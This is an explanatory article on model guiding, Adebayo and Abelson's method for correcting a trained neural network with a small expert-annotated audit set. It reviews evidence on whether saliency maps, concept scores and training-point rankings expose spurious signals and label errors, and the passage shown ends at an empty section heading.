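# Model guiding: correcting a trained network with a small audit set annotated by an expert

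## What is model guiding, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Model guiding is a method for correcting a neural network after training. An expert in the task, such as a radiologist or a loan officer, annotates each example in a small audit set with the right answer and how much each feature should count towards it. An algorithm then updates the network so that its predictions and feature importances match the expert's annotations. Julius Adebayo and Hal Abelson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced the method. Adebayo's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), which Abelson supervised, gives the fullest account of it. The thesis treats guiding as a form of model debugging, which means detecting and fixing a model's mistakes.

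The thesis uses an invented lending example to explain model guiding. A neural network takes in the text of a person's credit report and outputs a credit limit. One applicant has an income of 70,000, assets of 25,000, a college education and a credit score of 650, and the network sets the limit at 2,000. An auditor asks why and gets a list of features ranked by importance, with the postcode ahead of income, assets and credit score. The auditor objects that the postcode should not be important and that the other three should count for more. After the correction, the network sets the limit at 10,000.

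Adebayo does not say why the auditor objects, but the likely reason is that a postcode can stand in for the ethnic make-up of a neighbourhood. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the thesis cites as one reason to audit models, prohibits racial discrimination in credit decisions. In the dialogue, the auditor complains only about the ranking, and fixing it leads to the better limit. In the actual method, the expert also supplies the right limit.

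### How a model can score well and still be wrong

The networks in question learn by supervised learning. A developer collects n examples, each an input x (an X-ray, a credit report) paired with a label y (the diagnosis, the limit). The network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For every example a loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output lies from the label. A common choice for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled category: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

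$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples. The lending network is trained the same way, although its task is regression (predicting an amount) rather than classification (predicting a category).

This formula doesn't account for the reasons behind an output, so the model can use any feature that lowers the average loss, even one that a radiologist or a loan officer would reject. The formula also treats every label as correct, so a wrong label affects the parameters just as a right one does.

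Developers guard against bad models by measuring accuracy on a test set of examples held back from training. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples. It is much less likely to catch a network that relies on a misleading feature, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so the feature predicts the label there too.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) produced this failure on purpose. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to identify which of ten kinds of garment each image showed. They also added a shortcut that tended to go with a particular garment: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The strength of the link varied from 0.5 to 0.95, where 0.1 would be chance. They tested each network on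 images with the same link as the training images, and again on images with the shortcut assigned at random. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on the first test and fell on the second, most steeply for the square and the tint, so ranking the networks by the first test alone would have put them in the wrong order.

### Label errors and spurious signals

Adebayo defines a model bug as a network output that differs from the true label by at least a tolerance the user chooses. If a house is worth $100,000 and the user accepts errors of up to $10,000, a prediction of $95,000 is acceptable and a prediction of $50,000 is a bug. The thesis lists seven causes of bugs that appear once a trained model is in use, including inputs unlike anything in the training data and inputs that someone has altered to fool the model. Model guiding targets two of these causes.

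One problem is label error, where a training example has the wrong label. This is common in data annotated by crowds of paid workers. Adebayo cites a check of a thousand randomly drawn examples from Google's Emotions dataset, a collection of comments labeled by the feeling they express. About 30 percent of the labels were wrong. A network that fits such labels closely also learns the mistakes. If the errors are concentrated in one group of people, the network is unlikely to learn the right associations for that group.

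The other is the spurious signal, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The thesis describes a network trained to detect hip fractures on X-rays that turned out to rely mainly on the type of scanner used. The scanner has no bearing on whether a bone is broken, so the network's diagnoses would be unreliable at a hospital that assigned scanners to patients differently. Adebayo cites evidence that a deep network can learn a spurious signal that appears in as few as three training examples.

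To make the idea measurable, the thesis compares two domains, for example two hospitals. Write z for a feature, such as the presence of a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, and y for the label. The feature is spurious if its correlation with the label changes between the domains by at least a chosen tolerance τ:

$$\left|\,\mathrm{corr}(z^{(1)}, y^{(1)}) - \mathrm{corr}(z^{(2)}, y^{(2)})\,\right| \geq \tau$$

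Suppose the correlation between the tag and a pneumonia diagnosis is 0.8 at the first hospital, and the second hospital's X-rays have no tags. Adebayo sets the correlation at the second hospital to 0, so the difference is 0.8, and the tag counts as spurious under any tolerance up to 0.8.

Adebayo considered a causal definition, on which a signal is spurious if it plays no part in causing the outcome, but rejected it because the causes are usually unknown and ordinary training does not capture them. Under the definition adopted instead, if both hospitals tagged their pneumonia patients in the same way, the tag would not count as spurious. The postcode in the lending example may well track credit limits in every region of a country, so it could pass too, though the auditor would still want it removed. Elsewhere the thesis defines a spurious signal more loosely, as a feature that a domain expert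 considers unrelated to the task. This definition fits the lending case better. It is also closer to how the method works, since the update relies on the expert's judgment of which features matter and never computes a correlation between domains.

### What the corrected model has to satisfy

An expert's judgment must be expressed as numbers before it can affect the model. A feature importance is a number that measures how much, and in which direction, a feature contributes to a model's output. In a model that adds up weighted features, the weights are the feature importances. If the weight on income is 0.1, for example, an extra 1,000 of income raises the credit limit by 100. A deep network has no such weight for income, so researchers often use feature attribution, a family of methods that divide the output for one input among the parts of that input, such as its pixels or words. Model guiding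 instead starts by re-expressing the network in terms of features that the expert can name.

The method then imposes two requirements. On the audit examples,

1. the updated model's predictions must match the expert's labels, and
2. the updated model's feature importances must match the expert's importance scores.

Both requirements are necessary because a network can meet one without the other. It could output the correct amount for the loan applicant, 10,000, and still rank the postcode as the most important feature. It could also rank the features sensibly and get the amount wrong.

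Meeting the requirements produces new parameters for the network and a proposed new label for every training example. If the proposed label is far from the old one, the old label is probably wrong, and the proposed one is the suggested correction. If the importances for an example have changed a lot, the original network was probably relying on a spurious signal in that example. The expert then inspects both kinds of example.

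Adebayo likens the audit set to a unit test, a small check of one piece of a program against a known right answer. The comparison holds only partly, because a unit test detects a failure and leaves the repair to the programmer, whereas model guiding trains the network on the same examples that exposed the fault. Agreement with the audit set afterwards is therefore poor evidence that the fault is gone, and a fair assessment needs new examples.

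The thesis builds directly on DUTI, an earlier algorithm that also repairs a model using a few trusted examples. DUTI searches for the smallest change to the training labels that would make a model trained on them predict the trusted examples correctly. It handles only labels and is tailored to kernel logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than a deep network. Adebayo adds the second requirement, which addresses spurious signals, and extends the method to deep networks.

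In their survey *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) start from the training formula above and note that a developer can turn an expert's feedback into a change to the dataset, the loss function or the set of parameters that training may choose from. They also distinguish general advice ("ignore this factor") from feedback on particular examples. Model guiding mostly uses the second kind, both to relabel training data and to add terms to the loss. Chen and colleagues also caution that lawyers and regulators may not have time to label as much data as deep learning needs, which is a good reason to ask them to annotate a small audit set instead of rechecking the whole training set.

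### Where the method comes from

The idea first appeared in a workshop paper by Adebayo and Abelson, *Guiding Models with Expert Annotations*, and chapter 5 of the thesis develops it. The thesis lists presentations of the paper at the Princeton Symposium on Interpretability in Machine Learning and at a December 2021 workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS's *eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis* describes the workshop as being for developers and researchers who know their models well and need to debug them. Model guiding is instead meant for someone who knows the task but may know nothing about neural networks. None of the workshop's accepted papers has the title *Guiding Models with Expert Annotations*. Adebayo gave an invited talk there on how hard it is to detect reliance on spurious signals with explanation methods, and may have presented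 the guiding work as part of it.

When the thesis was submitted, a conference version of the model guiding chapter was still "to be submitted", but none can be found. ML Anthology's *Adebayo, Julius* lists ten conference and workshop papers up to 2025, and a second bibliography, *Julius Adebayo*, lists at least 21 publications from 2014 to 2025, including the thesis. Neither includes a paper on model guiding. Work from neighbouring chapters did appear at leading conferences: the critique of explanation methods at NeurIPS in 2020 and ICLR in 2022, and the study of label errors and fairness at ICLR in 2023. The case for model guiding thus rests on a seventeen-page thesis chapter that a doctoral committee examined but that has no published, conference-reviewed version.

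### "Guiding" and "guidance"

Anyone who searches for the method will mostly find something else. "Model guidance" is a common name for a wider practice: training a network with an explanation loss, a term that penalises disagreement between the model's feature importances and a human annotation. Dembinsky and colleagues call the family explanation-guided learning and give its classical form as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}$$

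where the first term is the ordinary loss on the labels, the second is the explanation loss, and the number λ sets how heavily the second counts.

The typical case is image classification. Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, train a network to name the objects in photographs while keeping its attributions inside boxes that people have drawn around those objects. *Attri-Net* (2024) uses one of their loss functions with pixel-level annotations. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, also use the term "model guidance", but argue that the usual attributions are too unreliable to train against and propose an objective that also makes the explanations more robust. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), on medical images, still uses a similar term, "explanation guidance".

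Adebayo and Abelson's method overlaps with explanation-guided learning. Its second requirement enters the update as a penalty on feature importances that don't match the expert's annotations, and the thesis acknowledges earlier work that trained models to match such annotations. But guiding starts from an already trained network, and the expert annotates named features such as income, while the image papers use regions of a picture. Guiding also allows the training labels to be revised, whereas the classical objective of explanation-guided learning takes them as given.

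## Why not find the faults by reading the model's explanations?

The first half of Adebayo's thesis tests whether post hoc explanations, which software computes from a trained model to explain its outputs, are good enough for debugging. The results are mostly negative, and they are the thesis's main argument for developing model guiding. Many developers already look for faults by reading such explanations, which is simpler than model guiding because model guiding takes an expert's time and changes the network.

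### Three kinds of explanation

The best-known kind is the saliency map, a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap over an image. A classifier computes a score for every class, and the simplest map for class k is the gradient of that class's score with respect to the input:

$$M(x) = \left|\nabla_x f_k(x)\right|$$

The software runs the image x through the network, then works backwards through the layers from the score f_k to calculate how fast that score changes with each pixel. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. Pixels with large gradients show up as bright spots.

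Several methods refine this basic map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network.

Concept scores start from an idea instead of pixels. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the tester collects images that contain a concept, such as a hospital tag, and others that don't. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups from the activations h in one of the network's hidden layers. Its weights form a vector v that points towards "tag", and the score is

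$$S = \nabla_h f_k(h) \cdot v$$

A positive score means that pushing the activations towards "tag" raises the model's score for class k. The tester learns only about concepts they thought to collect images for.

Training-point ranking explains an output by the training examples behind it. Influence functions, the version in the thesis, estimate how the loss on a test example z_t would change if a training example z_i counted slightly more:

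$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means that extra weight on z_i would lower the loss on z_t. If a network relies on a hospital tag, the list for a tagged X-ray should have other tagged X-rays at the top.

### Tests on models with planted faults

To grade an explanation, a researcher has to know what the model really relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) knew this because they planted the faults themselves. The thesis includes their results. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. They added a signal to the training images of the pre-puberty group: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

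They then checked that the network had learned the fault by adding the signal to X-rays it did not assign to the pre-puberty group and counting how often its answer switched to pre-puberty. They classed a network as faulty if it switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every signal and every class.

If a method's explanations look the same for a normal and a faulty network, nobody can use them to find the fault. The researchers compared explanation maps using a structural similarity index, on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The "ideal map" highlights only the planted signal.

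| Maps compared (bone-age X-rays) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged X-rays, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty network on blurred X-rays, against the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Faulty against normal network, on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged X-rays, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

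The first two rows cover a tester who knows which signal to look for. The maps found the tag and the stripes fairly well but missed the blur. The last row shows false alarms, where the maps highlighted the tag even in networks that ignored it. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding the tag but worst for false alarms. In another of the thesis's tests, its maps hardly changed when Adebayo replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers, so they may depend more on the picture than on the network.

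The third row covers a tester who doesn't know the signal and has only untagged X-rays to look at. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't help this tester detect the fault. The evidence is less clear than they suggest, because three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two networks. But a tester in a hospital has no normal version of the network to compare against, and a map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag that isn't there.

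The other two kinds of explanation also relied on the tester knowing what to look for. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the tester asked about them, but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms. When the tester asked only about the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints, the faulty network's scores were statistically indistinguishable from a normal network's. Training-point ranking returned other images with the signal, but only if the tester chose a test image that contained it.

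In a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy example, a perfect heatmap method and one that produced pure noise scored 0.991 and 0.996 on the measure for unknown signals, so the measure did not reveal that one was useless. They propose training a classifier to tell whether a network is faulty from an explanation alone. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks and held back 30 of each for testing. On one set of simple computer-generated shapes, the classifier was right at least 98 percent of the time using heatmaps, even when the images lacked the signal and a person would see nothing odd. On another set, it was right 72 to 83 percent of the time.

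So the explanations often contain information about the fault, even if people can't see it. But the classifier was trained on dozens of networks with the fault it was looking for, and a tester facing an unknown fault doesn't have such networks.

### Label errors

For label errors, Adebayo trained a network to tell birds from dogs, once with correct labels and once with 10 percent flipped, and compared the two networks' saliency maps for the same mislabelled pictures. The maps' similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods, so they would not help anyone find the wrong labels. This is not very surprising, since a network can use the same parts of a bird whichever label the picture carries. Training-point ranking does better here, because mislabelled examples tend to rank high.

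### What people made of the explanations

The analysis of the first user study in the thesis included 54 participants, most of them with some experience of machine learning. They played quality testers at a company selling a network that recognises ten breeds of dog. The study used one normal network and six with faults, such as random labels or partly random weights. For each network they saw, participants were shown pictures, the predicted breeds and saliency maps from one of three methods (Gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients), and rated its readiness for sale from 1 to 5. The study comes from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which calls human studies the gold standard for judging explanations.

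Participants approved the normal network and rejected those with random labels or weights, but they rejected them mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. A better test of the maps was a network trained on pictures in which every breed had its own background, with beagles always in a canyon and pugs on a highway. It was right 99 percent of the time on test pictures with the same backgrounds, so participants could detect the fault only from the maps, and their ratings varied widely.

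Adebayo and colleagues ran a second study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one group that the dog-breed network might rely on spurious signals and gave the other no warning. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, training-point rankings or only the predictions, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using the network.

Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty network a median rating of 4, while those who saw any kind of explanation gave it a 3. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two methods. The researchers conclude that no method worked for people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV worked for those who had. That is fair if "worked" means that people clearly rejected the faulty network. Still, unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave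 the normal network a median of 4 and the faulty one a 3, so these explanations did make them a little more wary of the faulty network. Unwarned people who saw training-point rankings gave both networks a 3.

### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

However, explanations have exposed faults in some models. In a well-known case that Adebayo and colleagues cite, the attribution method LIME revealed that a network identified wolves by the snow in the background. In a 2019 case, saliency maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared on many pictures of horses. The researchers had grouped similar maps before inspecting them, which *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes as an early step towards automating such audits. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) credits audits of this kind with repeatedly uncovering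 hidden failures in accurate models.

The watermark case now looks weaker. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A faint watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

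The researchers then applied five attribution methods, one of them with the settings from the horse study. All five highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. The watermark's presence explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the training condition explained at most 3 percent. The attribution maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The horse network may well have relied on the watermark, but the highlighting was poor evidence that it did.

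Work on sound recordings is more encouraging. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), the researchers added coughs to the training data of a network that recognises emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs with an AUROC of 0.92. In the example they show, a network trained on data without the added coughs also gave the cough some weight. The researchers consider this reasonable because that network's training data probably contained very few coughs. If so, some apparent false alarms may occur because an unfamiliar feature really did affect the network.

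*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) addresses the problem of unknown signals. The software cuts out the stretches of sound that explain a network's decisions, has AI models describe them in words, and lists the recurring concepts for a person to read. This exposed a network that relied on laughter to detect applause. Recognising a suspicious concept in the list is easier than guessing it in advance.

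### Can practitioners debug this way?

The results also depend on how people can use the explanations. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an interactive tool with several kinds of visual and written explanations. Two-thirds identified bugs, but some misread the explanations and settled on a wrong bug that fitted their existing beliefs. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, watched eight practitioners investigate language models. They started with ordinary performance checks and compared several kinds of evidence before trusting any of it. One obstacle was that they often did not know what an explanation revealed or what to do with it.

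In *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), eight researchers and engineers debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used a tool that broke the model's internal activations into components with rough meanings, such as "woman", and ranked them by their contribution to a prediction. At first, participants could only inspect this ranking. Later they could also use activation steering, which let them turn each component down to zero or up to double strength and watch the prediction change.

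One fault was that words written over a picture overrode its content, and the other was that swapping a man for a woman led the model to predict a lower-status job. Seven of the eight participants recognised the first fault, and all eight recognised the second. With steering, all eight corrected the wrong predictions in both tasks, though the one who hadn't recognised the first fault fixed it by trial and error. After using steering, six based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. But both faults were easy to see in the pictures. Steering also always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Three participants worried that changing one component would affect others.

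### Finding a fault does not repair it

Adebayo concedes that the inventors of these explanation methods meant them as general diagnostic aids, not as debugging tools. The tests also cover only image models, and the way a network is trained can affect how well its explanations work. But even if these tools found every fault, they would usually offer no way to fix it. A saliency map that correctly highlights a hospital tag does not change the network's parameters. The developer still has to mask the tags or collect new X-rays, and then retrain the network. Training-point ranking can flag a suspicious label but does not supply the right one.

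Steering comes closer to a repair, but it corrects one prediction at a time. Three participants in the study by Labarta and colleagues pointed out that such a correction may not carry over to other images. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) links finding faults to correcting them, for models built from named concepts. In six sessions, computer science students marked the concepts they considered spurious, as a starting point for changing the model. Ordinary explanation tools have no way to feed such judgments back into the model, so a radiologist who sees the tag highlighted on a saliency map cannot use the map to make the network ignore it.

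## What does the expert annotate, and how much is needed?

Model guiding turns the radiologist's judgment into annotations that an algorithm can use. The expert starts with a concept library, a list of the human-understandable features that ought to matter for the task. For the lending network, Adebayo suggests income, assets, credit score and level of education. The expert and the re-expressed network both use the concepts in this library. The expert then fills in four fields for each example in the audit set.

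### One example, field by field

The table shows how a loan officer might annotate the applicant from the lending example. The label, values and importances follow Adebayo's examples, but the confidence score is invented.

| Field | Symbol | Entry for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Label | $\tilde{y}_i$ | Credit limit of 10,000 |
| Concept values | $\tilde{a}_i$ | Income 70,000; assets 25,000; credit score 650; education: college |
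| Concept importances | $s_i$ | Income +1; assets +1; credit score +1; education 0 |
| Confidence | $c_i$ | 0.9 |

The label is the output that an ideal model would give. The officer therefore has to work out the right limit and can't just copy the one the bank granted. In a classification task, the label is a category, such as an age group for a hand X-ray.

The officer has to write out the concept values because the network reads the credit report only as text, and the software needs examples with known incomes to identify how the network represents income. In the lending case this is clerical work. In an image task, someone has to record whether each concept is present in every picture.

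An importance of +1 means that the concept should push the output up, −1 that it should push the output down, and 0 that it should not count. If the library included unpaid debts, they would probably get −1. The officer can't use this scale to indicate how much a concept should count, such as twice as much for income as for assets. Nor can the officer rank the concepts, even though the auditor's complaint in the lending example was about a ranking.

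The sign can be ambiguous too. A higher credit score usually means a higher limit, but a score of 650 may be low enough to reduce this applicant's limit. One officer might enter +1 for the general rule and another −1 for the effect on this applicant. The thesis defines +1 only as "positively relevant", which does not resolve the ambiguity.

The confidence score lets the expert be cautious about hard cases. During the update, it multiplies the penalty for deviating from the expert's label, so a score of 0.5 halves the influence of that label. It doesn't multiply the penalty for mismatched importances, so an officer who is sure of the limit but unsure whether education should matter can't record that doubt.

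The postcode, which the auditor objected to, isn't in this annotation because the library lists only concepts that ought to matter. This spares the expert from having to think of every feature the network might misuse, which was the main difficulty with the explanation methods. But the annotation also has no field for marking the postcode as 0, so the correction depends on whether the re-expressed network stops using it. An expert who already suspects the postcode could add it to the library and score it 0 throughout, although this stretches the definition of the library.

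### One set of importances or many

Normally the expert scores the importance of each concept separately for each example. Adebayo also allows a single set of scores for the whole task when the same considerations apply to every case. Lending could be such a task, since a lender is supposed to apply the same criteria to everyone. With four concepts and 150 applicants, the expert would then give 4 scores instead of 600.

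Scoring each example separately lets the expert record exceptions. An officer might want a degree to count for a recent graduate with no credit history, but not for another graduate who is about to retire. However, the re-expressed network ends in a linear model that uses the same weight for a concept across all applicants. A score of +1 for the first graduate and 0 for the second both affect that weight, so the network can't fully satisfy both. Separate scoring may therefore help less than the extra work suggests. With a single set of scores, though, one mistaken score affects every example.

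### Which examples, and how many?

Adebayo used between 25 and 150 audit examples per task. The bone-age network had 12,282 training X-rays, so an audit set of 150 would be about 1 percent as large. With a library of four concepts, each example takes ten entries if the expert scores importances separately, which makes 250 entries for the smallest audit set and 1,500 for the largest. The thesis does not test how the results change with the size of the audit set, so there is no evidence that 25 examples are enough or that 150 are better.

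Work on a related problem gives a rough idea of what such numbers can reveal. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, consider an outside auditor who can query a model but not look inside it, and who wants to know whether it is sensitive to one feature. One of their examples is a postcode that may affect loan rejections. The simplest approach is to submit random pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode and see whether the decision changes. Suppose it would change for a share ε of all such pairs. The chance that T random pairs all miss the effect is (1 − ε)^T, and keeping this chance below δ requires

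$$T \;\geq\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\epsilon)} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With δ at 5 percent, catching a postcode effect that changes about 11 percent of decisions takes 25 pairs. An effect on 2 percent of decisions takes 150 pairs, and an effect on 1 percent takes about 300. An audit set contains single annotated examples instead of matched pairs, so these figures don't apply exactly, but a small audit set is probably still better suited to finding common faults than rare ones.

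Yadav and colleagues also show that explanations can reduce the number of queries. For a linear classifier, one query is enough if the model's owner returns a counterfactual explanation, the nearest input that would get the opposite decision. The two inputs differ only in features with non-zero weights, so if the postcode changes, the model uses it. Model guiding similarly reduces the number of queries, because anyone can read the weights of the final linear model, but this works only for concepts in the library.

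The audit set should contain new examples, because the network has already fitted its training data and its predictions there reveal little about its faults. Adebayo goes further and says that new examples are required, because a subset of the training data would leave the network unchanged. That is true if the expert agrees with both the training labels and the network's importances. But an expert who rechecked 100 training X-rays might find some wrong labels, or give a score of 0 to a concept that the network uses heavily, and either would give the update something to correct.

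Elsewhere the thesis also requires examples from a different domain, such as another hospital. New X-rays from a hospital that tags its pneumonia patients won't reveal that a network relies on the tag, so some X-rays must come from a hospital without tags. This requirement is hard to meet for a developer whose data all come from one hospital.

An experiment by Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, shows how much the domain can matter. They trained a network to classify the person in a photograph as male or female, and put a green star in the corner of a third of the men's training photographs. The network correctly classified 74 percent of photographs without stars. On 500 new photographs, with stars on all the women's and none of the men's, it was right only 43.8 percent of the time and misclassified 77.6 percent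 of the women. New photographs with stars only on men's pictures, as in training, would probably have hidden the fault.

### How far the unit-test comparison goes

The audit set has known correct labels, and a prediction passes if it falls within the chosen tolerance of its label. Guiding also trains the network on these labels, so testing the corrected network requires a second, held-out set.

This second set adds to the expert's work. An expert who has annotated 150 examples could use 100 for the correction and keep 50 for the test. If the corrected network gets 45 of the 50 right, its accuracy is 90 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell a repaired network from a badly broken one, but not to compare two similar methods. The held-out examples need labels for this test, and importance scores too if the tester wants to check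 the second requirement.

The star experiment shows that the held-out examples also have to differ from the audit set in the right way. Sun and colleagues built DeepFuse, a tool that lets developers mark the area of each picture that the network should attend to. The software then fine-tunes the network on the new photographs, with an extra penalty for attending elsewhere. Accuracy on a separate test set was 47.6 percent before the correction, 79.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs, and 82.95 percent on average after fine-tuning with the developers' markings.

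The test photographs, like those used for the correction, had stars on all the women and none of the men, so a network could have scored well by learning that a star means a woman. There is some evidence of a real improvement, because the overlap between the network's attention and the person rose from 0.12 to 0.26 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.39 with the markings, where 1 is a perfect match. But the accuracy figures don't measure how much of the gain came from looking at the person. A test with the stars removed or assigned at random would have been more informative.

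Yadav and colleagues observe that most audits rely on a separate test set, often assembled ad hoc, which leaves it unclear what passing signifies. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, give passing a precise meaning. In their framework, AuditAI, a unit test states a condition and the range of inputs over which it must hold. For example, a network that detects eyeglasses must give the same answer for a face turned by up to 30 degrees as for the same face looking straight ahead. In general, the test requires

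$$F(x, y) \leq 0 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } e_i(x) \in \mathcal{S}_i, \qquad y = f(x)$$

where f is the network, e_i extracts the property that varies (here, the angle), S_i is the permitted range, and F is at most zero when the output is acceptable.

To check this, AuditAI links the network to an image generator, so both use the same internal representation. Ideally, one number in this representation corresponds to the angle of the face. The software takes a range of values for that number and calculates, layer by layer, the highest and lowest outputs that any value in the range could produce. If the worst case is acceptable, the network passes for the whole range. The developer lists the verified ranges on a specification sheet, and users can check whether a new picture falls within them.

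Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that a thorough audit needs a clear separation between development and testing. They then relax this rule by training the network to pass the tests, much as model guiding does. This is easier to defend in AuditAI, because a pass is a proof about every value in a range, while a pass on an audit set covers only the examples in it. However, the proof covers only variations around particular training examples. The range on the specification sheet is a statistical summary of those, so a new picture within the range has no proof of its own. The proof also depends on the chosen number tracking the angle.

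Two tools for language models test behaviour more informally. CheckList includes tests in which the tester changes a detail that should not matter, such as a place name, and expects the same prediction. AdaTest, which Adebayo mentions as related work, uses one language model to generate tests for another, with a person in the loop. As in CheckList, a loan officer could change only the postcode on held-out applications. If the credit limits moved, the network would still be using the postcode, even if its concept weights suggested otherwise. This test would address the auditor's complaint directly, even if the postcode were not in the concept library.

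### Can experts annotate reliably?

Adebayo does not say who annotated the audit sets, how long annotation took or whether a second expert would have annotated them the same way. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people corrected models in other ways.

Annotation can take little time if software drafts the annotations. Twelve people, most of them experienced developers of image networks, used DeepFuse to review and correct the 500 photographs in an average of 25 minutes, or about three seconds per photograph. DeepFuse flagged pictures that might need correction and outlined the relevant object, so participants often only had to confirm the outline. All twelve produced a more accurate network than ordinary fine-tuning did.

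Even so, six of the twelve said that deciding which part of an image the network should use could be subjective, although the task was easy because the relevant area was simply the person. Sun and colleagues expect clear guidelines to be needed more in tasks that require specialist knowledge, such as diagnosing tuberculosis from chest X-rays. They also chose a training method designed to tolerate inaccurate or incomplete outlines. Model guiding's only comparable safeguard is the confidence score, which helps only if experts know when they are likely to be wrong.

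Sun and colleagues had earlier interviewed five engineers, who were interested in human corrections but concerned about the effort involved. One was unlikely to adopt a tool that took more effort than current ways of diagnosing a model. Another said annotators would probably need training. The engineers also considered accuracy the most important measure, so they might resist a correction that improved a network's reasoning but slightly reduced its accuracy.

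In the first of two studies in which healthcare workers worked with a diabetes prediction model, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024, *EXMOS*) gave 70 participants 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy by changing its training data. Participants could remove a variable, exclude patients outside a chosen range, or apply automatic corrections. Of those who saw explanations of both the training data and the model, 88.8 percent raised the accuracy, compared with about half of those who saw only one kind of explanation. Those who saw both kinds also reported a heavier workload.

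This is encouraging, but participants were not annotating importances, and they saw the test accuracy after each change. They could keep trying until it rose, so higher accuracy is weak evidence of a better model.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also interviewed 30 healthcare workers. Sixteen found explanations of the model alone, including its ranking of risk factors, insufficient or hard to act on. Participants mostly relied on their own knowledge to judge which factors mattered, which suggests they could supply importance scores, though the scores might differ between experts. One participant considered glucose the most important variable and said that some endocrine specialists might regard insulin as important while nurses would not. On an audit form, the specialist would presumably enter +1 for insulin and the nurse 0. This is one person's impression, and measuring agreement would require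 several experts to annotate the same patients independently.

The second study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), compared manual changes to the training data with automatic corrections that participants only had to select. Each group had 37 people. In the manual group, 84 percent raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67 percent in the automatic group. Expert knowledge may explain the difference, but so may the wider choice of changes available to the manual group. On average, 71 percent of a manual participant's attempts improved accuracy, and some of the others made the model worse.

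### The cost of a wrong annotation

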